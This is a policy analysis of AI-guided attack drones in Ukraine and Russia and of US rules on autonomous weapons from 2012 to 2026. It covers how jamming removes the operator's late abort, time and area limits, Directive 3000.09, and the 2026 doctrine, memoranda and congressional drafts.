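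The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Suppose pilots launch 100 drones, 40 get close enough for the pilot to mark a target, and 30 of those hit it. The success rate is 75% per marked target but 30% per launch. Comparing the 75% with an unguided rate per launch would greatly exaggerate the value of guidance. "Hit" is also a loose term, since pilots expect the drone to land within a reasonable distance of the aim point, not necessarily where it would destroy a tank.

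Ukraine bought about 10,000 drones with AI guidance in 2024, roughly 0.5% of its total. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have such guidance, and it predicted "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". That increase is hard to reproduce, because if half the drones in a fleet of the same size became four times as likely to hit, total hits would rise to 2.5 times the original number. According to Zhluktenko, many Ukrainian drones could lock on to a target by 2026, but no measured hit rate for that year appears to be public.

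### Who chose the target?

With terminal guidance, a person has seen a particular vehicle and decided to attack it. With other software, a person specifies only an area and some kinds of target, and the software selects and attacks whatever it finds that matches. Only a weapon of this second type clearly meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon system, and the American directive of 2012 made the same distinction for weapons that lose contact with their operators.

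The distinction can become unclear during an attack. If a marked lorry drives behind some trees and two lorries come out, the software has to select which one to follow. It would then be choosing a target, although from only two candidates. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, a Ukrainian news report from 2026, describes such "automatic target reacquisition" as an important use of computer vision.

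Ukraine has no legal definition of "autonomous", and its military often uses the word for any unmanned machine, so reports about "autonomous" drones need careful reading. In early 2025 Bondar told Nover, in *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, found that both sides were adding limited functions such as terminal guidance but had not yet developed drones run fully by AI.

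Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a report that Ukrainian drones in a "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, with no human oversight. According to Tom's Hardware, the account came from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker who spoke to New Scientist at a Ukrainian embassy press event. He said that Ukraine sent ten drones, and that piloted drones later inspected the area and found that the victims included "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

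He may well be telling the truth, but he makes drones and so has an interest in the claim. The attacking drones also sent back no video, so the inspection could show who was dead but not how the software had selected them. Even if the test happened as he describes, it would not necessarily contradict the 2025 assessments, because a single trial does not show that a weapon is in regular use.

Accounts of the Hornet disagree more directly. In *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026), Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence analysis company Janes, says Ukraine could launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto military targets "as they find them". Zhluktenko says that every system now in service keeps significant human involvement, especially in choosing targets. They could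 both be right if the software finds possible targets and a person approves one over the satellite link, but Brown's description leaves it unclear whether a person gives that approval.

In Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, describes a Russian Molniya drone that struck a Ukrainian installation and had no control antenna. The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone by radio, but weaker evidence that software chose the target, because a person can select a fixed installation before launch. UNIAN's *Силы обороны впервые сбили российские дроны "Молния" с искусственным интеллектом* reports that Ukrainian units first shot down drones of this kind in late June 2026, and that Russian forces were launching up to ten at various times of day. If so, Russian forces are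 using them regularly.

In August 2026 The New York Times reported that a Russian drone guided entirely by AI had killed three Ukrainians. Beskrestnov says both countries are in the early stages of testing automatic target selection in combat, which is probably the best description of the situation in late 2026. Terminal guidance to a target chosen by a person is in wide use. Reports of tests of software that selects targets are credible, but no independent investigation appears to have confirmed that a particular death resulted from the software's selection.

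### What the operator loses

The late abort, an order to break off an attack that has already begun, is the control most at risk from jamming. A pilot might give this order after seeing a child walk up to the target or realising that the vehicle is an ambulance. If jamming cuts the link, the drone cannot receive the order. Other controls can still work because people set them beforehand.

| Human control | Drone following a marked target | Drone searching an area alone |
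|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | Survives, because a person made it before the link failed | A person chooses only the area and the kinds of target |
| Time and area limits | Survive if the drone can enforce them itself | Survive on the same condition, and matter much more |
| Self-disarming after a miss or a time limit | Survives, because it needs no signal | Survives |
| Late abort | Lost when the link fails | Lost, or absent from the start if the drone has no receiver |

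An unlock code can also work without a radio link if the operator enters it before launch. CSIS says that one widely used Ukrainian targeting system requires a PIN before each mission, so an enemy who captures the drone cannot use its targeting function. Like a nuclear use-authorisation code, the PIN restricts who can use the weapon but cannot prevent an authorised user from making a bad decision.

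### Recallable and jammable

Soldiers who favour onboard guidance argue that the enemy can jam any weapon they can recall. The argument is strong when a drone is designed to stop its attack if it loses the radio signal, like a boat that idles when it loses its signal.

But a designer can instead program the drone to continue its attack when it receives no signal, and still let it accept an order to stop. Jamming would block that order but not the attack, and on flights without jamming the pilot could still abort late. Terminal guidance that lets a pilot intervene while the link works is close to this design. A drone can therefore resist jamming without giving up recall altogether, though recall will sometimes fail and the enemy will have some control over when.

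A better argument for removing the link completely is that sending video reveals the drone to the signal detectors that soldiers on both sides carry. After examining the Molniya, Beskrestnov warned that a drone detector "no longer saves you". Even so, a drone could stop transmitting and still receive a recall order. The pilot would no longer have video, but might learn of a reason to call off the attack from a soldier or another drone near the target.

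Defenders of terminal guidance can also point out that many older weapons cannot be aborted late in an attack. An artillery shell fired at a target 15 kilometres away is in the air for most of a minute, and nobody can call it back. A drone whose pilot watched the target until ten seconds before impact may be under closer control than the shell. However, unlike a shell, which goes where the crew aimed it, the drone follows its target, even if the lorry its pilot marked pulls up beside a bus.

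### Changed circumstances and mistaken tracking

The International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended since 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the kinds of target and on the duration, area and scale of use, and it wants human supervisors to be able to intervene and switch the weapon off in time. A drone can stay within the limits on targets and use without a radio link, but supervisors need a link to intervene.

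A drone that only follows a marked vehicle probably falls outside the Red Cross's definition of an autonomous weapon, because a person selected the target, but the concern about changed circumstances still applies. The laws of war require attackers to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. They also forbid attacks on people who are surrendering, and soldiers in Ukraine have surrendered to drones. A pilot whose screen is blank cannot see any of this, so it makes more sense to require the pilot to consider, before marking the target, what might change while nobody can see it. Arguing instead that the duty to cancel never arises, because nothing becomes apparent to the pilot, would reward an army for choosing weapons that leave its pilots blind.

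The software can also track the wrong object, even if nothing about the original target has changed. CSIS lists fast-moving and camouflaged targets, bad weather and decoys among the causes of difficulty. Developers have to keep retraining the software as the enemy changes its camouflage, so an outdated model is a maintenance failure, much like the missing no-strike list at Kunduz. CSIS also describes a product that can recognise civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks and infantry. Recognising a minivan does not show whether soldiers or a family are inside. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN that such software compares camera images with stored examples and does not understand the situation as an operator does.

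No confirmed case of a Ukrainian drone switching from a marked target to the wrong one appears to have been published. The lack of published cases is weak evidence that such switches don't happen, because the video ends when the link fails and the drone usually destroys itself along with any record of what it was following.

In a documented example involving an older weapon, Argentine aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at a group of British ships during the Falklands War in 1982. The warships protected themselves by launching clouds of metal strips to confuse the missiles' radar, but the missiles continued searching and hit the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a merchant ship carrying helicopters and supplies for the British forces. Twelve people died. The *Atlantic Conveyor* was part of the British force, but a hospital ship in the same place would have been in similar danger, and nobody could have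 recalled the missiles.

### Limiting the time alone

Terminal guidance makes a drone more resilient to losing its radio link by moving human control to an earlier point in the attack. The unattended interval is the time between the last moment when a person could have stopped the attack and impact. The longer it lasts, the less certain it is that the drone will hit what the pilot chose.

Suppose a drone flies at 25 metres a second, and people who should not be harmed come into the danger area around a target at random, once an hour on average. If *r* is that rate and *t* is the unattended interval, the chance that at least one arrives during the interval is

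1 − e^(−*rt*)

The table applies this to distances from public accounts, using illustrative values for the speed and the rate of arrival.

| Distance flown alone | Time alone | Chance that someone arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 250 m, about the radius of a small jammer | 10 seconds | 0.3% |
| 1 km, a typical range for recognising a target in combat | 40 seconds | 1.1% |
| 3 km, the longest autonomous run of one product | 2 minutes | 3.3% |
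| 160 km, a flight to a rough target area | 1 hour 47 minutes | 83% |

In the first case, even with a perfect link, a delay of two to three seconds and another second for the pilot to react would make an order to stop too late for anything that happened in the last three or four of the ten seconds. Terminal guidance over such a short distance therefore removes only six or seven seconds in which the pilot could have aborted the attack.

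The 160-kilometre flight also differs because no person may have seen the target at all. An expert interviewed by UNN warned that an error while a drone flies 200 kilometres on its own could make it act against its purpose and threaten friendly forces or civilians. He expected operators to remain necessary in the medium term, at least to guide the drone to the right area.

CSIS reports that the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone, could fly parts of its route by itself but relied mainly on an operator for the final approach. This allows a late abort, but it also means the drone relies on the operator when a jammer near the target is most likely to interfere.

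A commander could also use the formula to set a time limit on unattended guidance. Where people arrive at a rate of one an hour, keeping the chance of an arrival below 1% would limit it to about 36 seconds. In an empty field where someone passes once a day, the limit would be about 14 minutes. On a street where someone passes every minute, it would be 0.6 seconds, which in practice rules out an attack that depends on unattended guidance. A single limit for all places would therefore be too strict for the field or too loose for the street.

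The drone also has to know its position to enforce an area limit, but jammers often block satellite navigation as well as the control link. The same jamming can therefore prevent a late abort and disable the boundary that was supposed to replace it. Some drones find their position by comparing camera images with stored maps, but fog or smoke could then disrupt both the tracking and the boundary check.

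A time limit needs only a clock. It also limits distance, since a drone with a top speed of 25 metres a second cannot fly more than a kilometre in 40 seconds. But if a headwind slowed the drone to 20 metres a second, a 40-second timer would cause a wrongful block by disarming it 200 metres short of a target one kilometre away. Commanders who see this happen will want longer timers, which will also leave the drone armed without a radio link for longer on calm days.

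International law already contains a time limit of this kind for some landmines. A 1996 protocol requires that at least 90% of the anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft destroy themselves within 30 days. Each must also have a backup that makes it inert, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. The backup commonly relies on a battery running down, which requires no outside signal. An attack drone would need a much shorter limit, but it could use the same principle, with a timer that disarms the charge and a separate circuit that loses power soon afterwards.

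In September 2026 a United Nations group of government experts agreed that people can exercise control over autonomous weapons through measures taken before their use as well as during it, but left people to judge which measures each case requires. A time limit of a few seconds may be enough for a drone that follows a marked vehicle. If a drone searches an area, nobody has looked at the target, and a time limit cannot make up for that, so the commander also has to know who else is likely to be there.

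## United States rules for autonomous weapons, 2012 to 2026

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023, sets different rules for a drone that follows a marked lorry and one that searches a valley for any lorry. In June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision within 90 days. The Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December 2026, so the 2023 text is the latest available.

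The directive is department policy, not an act of Congress. It is precise about who must test and approve a weapon but vague about how safe the weapon must be.

### What counts as autonomous

The 2012 definition, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it, covered weapons that select and engage targets without further intervention by a "human operator". The 2023 text omits "human", which probably makes no practical difference because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

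A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The Department of Defense counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific group, but not all tanks of a given model. A commander who sends a drone against six tanks on a certain road is using a semi-autonomous weapon. If the commander orders the same drone, with the same software, to attack any tank of a given model in the valley, the weapon is autonomous.

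Some homing missiles search for a target only after launch. They count as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that the seeker will find only the intended target when it switches on. Because the legal category depends on how the crew fires the missile, an inspector can't determine the category by examining the missile.

An autonomous weapon is "operator-supervised" if its design lets a person stop an engagement before the weapon does unacceptable damage. A stop button isn't enough if the damage happens too quickly for a person to prevent it, as it did at Lohatla.

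These definitions focus on the weapon that delivers force. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes widening them to include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. A program that sends target lists to crewed aircraft could then face the same tests as an armed drone. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favors updating the existing definitions.

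### The requirements

Most of the directive applies to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. It excludes mines, cyber weapons, unguided munitions and unarmed vehicles. The directive therefore did not cover the unarmed drone boat that capsized its support boat in 2025.

| Subject | What the 2023 text requires | Weapons covered |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | A design that allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Autonomous and semi-autonomous |
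| Testing | Realistic trials against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures | Autonomous and semi-autonomous |
| Changes | New tests to confirm that critical safety features still work | Autonomous and semi-autonomous |
| Reprogramming | Proof that engineers can quickly reprogram the software on new data | Those with AI |
| Time and area | An engagement that stays within the commander's limits, or else ends or waits for an operator's input | Autonomous and semi-autonomous |
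| Tampering | Anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity in proportion to the possible harm | Autonomous and semi-autonomous |
| Operator interface | Clear display of the system's status, of what it will do and of what the operator must do | Autonomous and semi-autonomous |
| Lost communications | No separate rule | None |
| Senior approval | Review before formal development and again before fielding | Autonomous, unless exempt |

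The directive's most technical rule covers retesting. Engineers describe a weapon as a set of operating states, such as standby, ready and firing, and the possible transitions between them. Under the directive, a new or revised state needs its own tests, and a change to the list of transitions may require new trials of the whole system. These wider trials are sensible because a weapon whose individual states work correctly can still change between them unexpectedly. The Patriot crew who returned their launchers to ready in 2003 did not realise that the next step would be automatic.

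A learned policy is harder to retest in parts. Retraining may change parameters throughout the program, so a fix for one kind of target can alter the response to another. The directive calls for automated testing tools wherever feasible, which makes repeated tests practical. But repeated tests in a simulator that omits friendly aircraft cannot show how the policy responds to them.

The directive requires "acceptable levels" of risk but sets no numerical limit like the fuze designers' one accident in a million. It makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds. Omitting a number is partly reasonable, because no single limit could suit both a jammer and a missile, but a weapon's builders can't show that they have met a limit until someone sets one.

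"Appropriate" human judgement is also open to interpretation. The American government explained in 2018 that the right level varies with the weapon and the circumstances, and that judgement does not require manual control. A commander may exercise judgement by deciding where and when to switch the weapon on. This flexibility lets one policy cover both a ship's gun and a long-range drone, but makes it hard to prove that a design breaks the rule.

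The directive also does not require a stand-alone backup or a maintenance schedule. Designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures, but may choose how. The closest thing to a maintenance requirement is a duty to monitor for changes in data, use or surroundings that could cause failures. This monitoring might reveal that a radar is operating among unfamiliar aircraft, but would not necessarily reveal a mechanical fault such as a sheared pin.

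### What changed in 2023

The revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24. Breaking Defense reported that it added ethical principles for AI, a flowchart of the approval process and a working group to advise officials, but no major new limits. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision, called it "not a major policy change" and said it banned no particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the policy had not changed radically, but considered it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

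Two smaller changes affect what a weapon does when operators cannot communicate with it. The 2012 directive limited how long an engagement could take, and the 2023 version added a limit on its geographic area. The 2012 directive also prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles from selecting targets that an operator had not already chosen if communications failed. The 2023 version omits this rule.

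The omission may matter less than it seems, because a drone that starts choosing its own targets when it loses its link has an autonomous mode and so needs senior approval unless it is exempt. But the old rule prohibited that behaviour outright in this class of weapon, and officials can now approve it. The time and area limits still apply, although jamming satellite navigation can disable the area limit.

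### Who has to approve

An autonomous weapon needs approval from the under secretaries for policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development. It needs a second approval before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition taking the place of the under secretary for research in the review. Fielding means operational use, so a weapon in an experiment has not reached the second review.

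Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from these reviews. So are autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as some jammers. The other exemptions cover supervised weapons that defend against sudden or massed attacks and target equipment rather than people. In 2012 these weapons had to be defending bases or vehicles with people in them, but the 2023 version also allows them to defend uncrewed vehicles.

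The imaginary frigate's gun would be exempt, and Patriot in its automatic mode probably would be too. Senior officials therefore concentrate on unfamiliar weapons and need not review a kind of weapon that has already killed friendly aircrew. Exempt weapons still have to pass the ordinary tests. The exemption is easiest to justify where people will die if the weapon doesn't fire in time. When an uncrewed boat is defending itself, holding fire may mean losing only the boat.

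In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review, but the Pentagon must still test the weapon and have lawyers examine it. Congress also requires the Pentagon by law to report any such waiver, explain any change to the directive within 30 days, and submit a yearly report through 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

### April 2026: the targeting doctrine

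In April 2026 the US military revised its doctrine for choosing targets but did not release the text. Bloomberg News reviewed a copy and described it in a report carried by NDTV. A new chapter describes a move from systems in which a person initiates an action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, fast-moving wars and rivals' advances may require "completely autonomous systems".

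The document is more cautious than those phrases suggest. It warns commanders not to rely too heavily on AI without human oversight and holds them responsible for obeying the laws of war. It also calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That may be true of the department's current AI tools, but Patriot's conventional software could fire without an operator's approval in the 1980s.

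Under the directive, a weapon that starts an engagement while a person watches is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The Pentagon could already approve such weapons, so the doctrine did not legalise anything new. It did make them part of the military's internally published view of how it expects to fight. The person watching needs time and independent information to be useful.

AI could supply some of that information. Targeting experts suggested to Bloomberg that software might compare a proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to examine. Weeks before the military approved the revised doctrine, the Pentagon had announced an investigation into a strike that hit an Iranian school beside a naval base and killed an estimated 120 children. An automated map check would be a useful inhibit because it need not use the sensor data or target list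 that led to the mistake, though it would fail if the map was as outdated as the list.

### June: the presidential memorandum

Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on 5 June 2026. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required a review every year after that. The memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI.

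*Speed Over Caution* (2026), published in Small Wars Journal, interprets the White House's National Security Presidential Memorandum on AI as a move from putting cautious governance first to putting speed first. The civil-liberties group EPIC went further in the title of *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The memorandum does emphasize speed, but it also orders rigorous testing, standard test methods within 120 days, and plans for an AI test range.

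Its definition of robustness sets a high standard, requiring a system to maintain performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". A safety filter that works only while an aircraft is intact would have difficulty meeting this standard. The definition of controllability is looser. It requires the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed, but does not specify that a person must do so, so an automatic monitor could qualify.

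The memorandum also affects the limits that AI developers place on the use of their products. Anthropic, which supplies AI to the Pentagon's classified networks, fell out with the department after insisting that the technology was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable such a system, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant temporary exceptions. According to Fudan University, an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations connects the clause on disabling systems to the Anthropic dispute.

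It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline. It may have missed the date, or it may have issued a revision without making it public, as it did with the targeting doctrine. If it did issue an unpublished revision, the defence committees in Congress should have received an explanation, but the public might not know.

### Congress: manual control and a record of failures

Also in June, the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules for autonomous weapons into its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes them. They would write the directive's review process into law and require:

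- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or end an engagement
- fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- adequate monitoring data for the people in control
- records of the data and logic used to select targets

The draft would also forbid the use of AI to decide on a nuclear launch. However, it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. The language came largely from two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

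These requirements are more concrete than "appropriate" judgement, but would be hard to apply to every weapon. Manual control is impossible once a jammer cuts a drone's only link. Manual control can also remove protection, as at Lohatla, where the computer enforced the firing boundaries only in electric mode. A law that required a safe response to a lost link, and checks that still worked in manual mode, would address the danger more directly.

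The records could be especially useful to investigators. But before impact, an attack drone would have to transmit the record of why it selected its target, which is easy over a good link but difficult under jamming.

The draft would also create a central incident repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Pooling reports is useful because the worst faults are rare. Suppose a fault causes a near miss once in 5,000 friendly flights, and 41,000 such flights are spread evenly over 60 air-defence batteries. Each battery would handle about 683 flights and have about a 13% chance of at least one near miss, while all 60 together would have about eight. If each battery reports its near misses, engineers may find the pattern before the fault kills anyone.

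South Africa might have learned from a repository of reports about the broken pin on a gun abroad. A repository would have helped the Patriot crews of 1991 less, because the data on the drifting range gate had already reached the right office. Someone also has to analyse the reports and tell crews what to do.

The House of Representatives passed its own version of the act in July. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House bill would set up a programme to track and correct AI-related incidents and weaknesses across the department. A broken gearbox on an autonomous gun might not qualify, but the Senate committee's record of system failures would be more likely to include it.

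The manual-control rule and the incident repository were still proposals in early December, and no final text of the act appears to be public. A Senate vote to begin debate failed on 14 July, and negotiators were still working on a final version in late November, according to Huber (2026), in *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?*. By then the Democrats had won control of both chambers, starting in January. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the act's future uncertain and listed spending and the conflict with Iran as the main disputes.

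### September: delay as a risk

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's counter-drone memo of September treats delay as a risk and bars repeated safety reviews. Vincent (2026) writes in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the memo is meant to reform the Pentagon's lengthy approval processes for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons.

Delay is a real risk that can be weighed against the risk of a fault. Suppose, as an invented example, that a base suffers one dangerous drone attack a month and a new gun would stop half of these attacks. A six-month review would let through three attacks that the gun would have stopped. Suppose the gun also has a hidden fault that makes it fire at a friendly aircraft once in every 1,000 flights past the base, and there are 100 such flights a month. Over five years, it would fire at six friendly aircraft.

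If the review has a 50% chance of finding the fault, it prevents three of those shots on average. This may well be worth three extra attacks, depending on the harm each does. But if a second review of the same design has only a 5% chance of finding what the first missed, it prevents at most 0.3 shots for the same delay. Repeating a review of an unchanged weapon in unchanged conditions is therefore often a poor use of time.

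Deciding what has stayed the same is difficult. The software that failed on Ariane 5 had worked on Ariane 4, and a counter-drone gun that is safe at a remote desert base might be dangerous beside a busy airfield. If officials treated a check for the airfield as a repeat, the ban would conflict with the directive's rule on retesting a weapon after its surroundings change.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command and the test office

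Hegseth has also been bringing the Pentagon's drone programmes together. *Under new management* (Williams, July 2026) reports that he ordered the Pentagon to create a single manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. On 30 September he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters led by a four-star officer.

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon planned to choose a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command working at a basic level by 1 October. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, which the Senate committee's draft would provide. The planners wrote that if Congress passed no such law, the defence secretary could delegate his existing powers.

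The new command may blur the directive's division of labour. The military services design and test most weapons, and combatant commands use them within approved limits. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities", and the planners intended to discuss acquisition powers with Congress. A command that both bought and used drones would learn quickly from its failures, but it would also have a strong interest in declaring a drone ready for use.

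That makes an outside tester more valuable. The Pentagon's operational test office sets standards for realistic trials and evaluates the results. It found the Sergeant York unreliable. The Senate committee's draft would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against an adapting enemy. But the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The two proposals are hard to reconcile unless the services take over much of the testing or automated tools make it far cheaper.

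### Speed and trust

People who want fewer reviews can make a strong case because the software in these weapons now changes so often. Ukrainian developers keep retraining theirs as the enemy changes its camouflage. If developers updated the software every two weeks and had to repeat the 3,000 trials needed to show a failure rate below one in 1,000 for each update, they would need 78,000 trials a year. A range that ran 100 live trials a day would take more than two years to test one year's updates. By then the enemy would have changed its camouflage again, and the approved version might be the least effective one.

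On this view, a rival that fields imperfect weapons in large numbers will find their faults sooner because it has more of them in use. Written limits can also cause deaths by wrongly blocking a weapon, and no reviewer has to take responsibility when a soldier dies because a defence arrived late. The argument is particularly strong for weapons that shoot down drones, since they defend people and aim at machines.

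Approving a weapon quickly gains little if the first serious accident leads the military to restrict its use. The Army lost much of the use of two weapons it had already fielded because it stopped trusting them: Patriot, after the friendly-fire deaths of 2003, and the SWORDS robots, which were kept behind sandbags in Iraq. Such restrictions tend to be cruder than the safeguards engineers could have built beforehand.

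An unreliable weapon also doesn't become effective because an enemy is moving quickly. A drone that attacks its own side, or that a simple decoy can draw away, helps the enemy no matter how early it is fielded. Commanders can give a weapon more autonomy when they know that testers have looked for such faults.

The two sides disagree more about who must wait for tests than about the tests themselves. Automated tests after each software change, with live trials for changes to firing or targeting, could meet part of the demand for speed. Simple limits on separate hardware would help too, because engineers would not have to prove them again each time they retrained the software. But the time saved by dropping the senior review is unknown. The Pentagon does not appear to have published how long that review takes, how many weapons have been through it or how many faults it has found.
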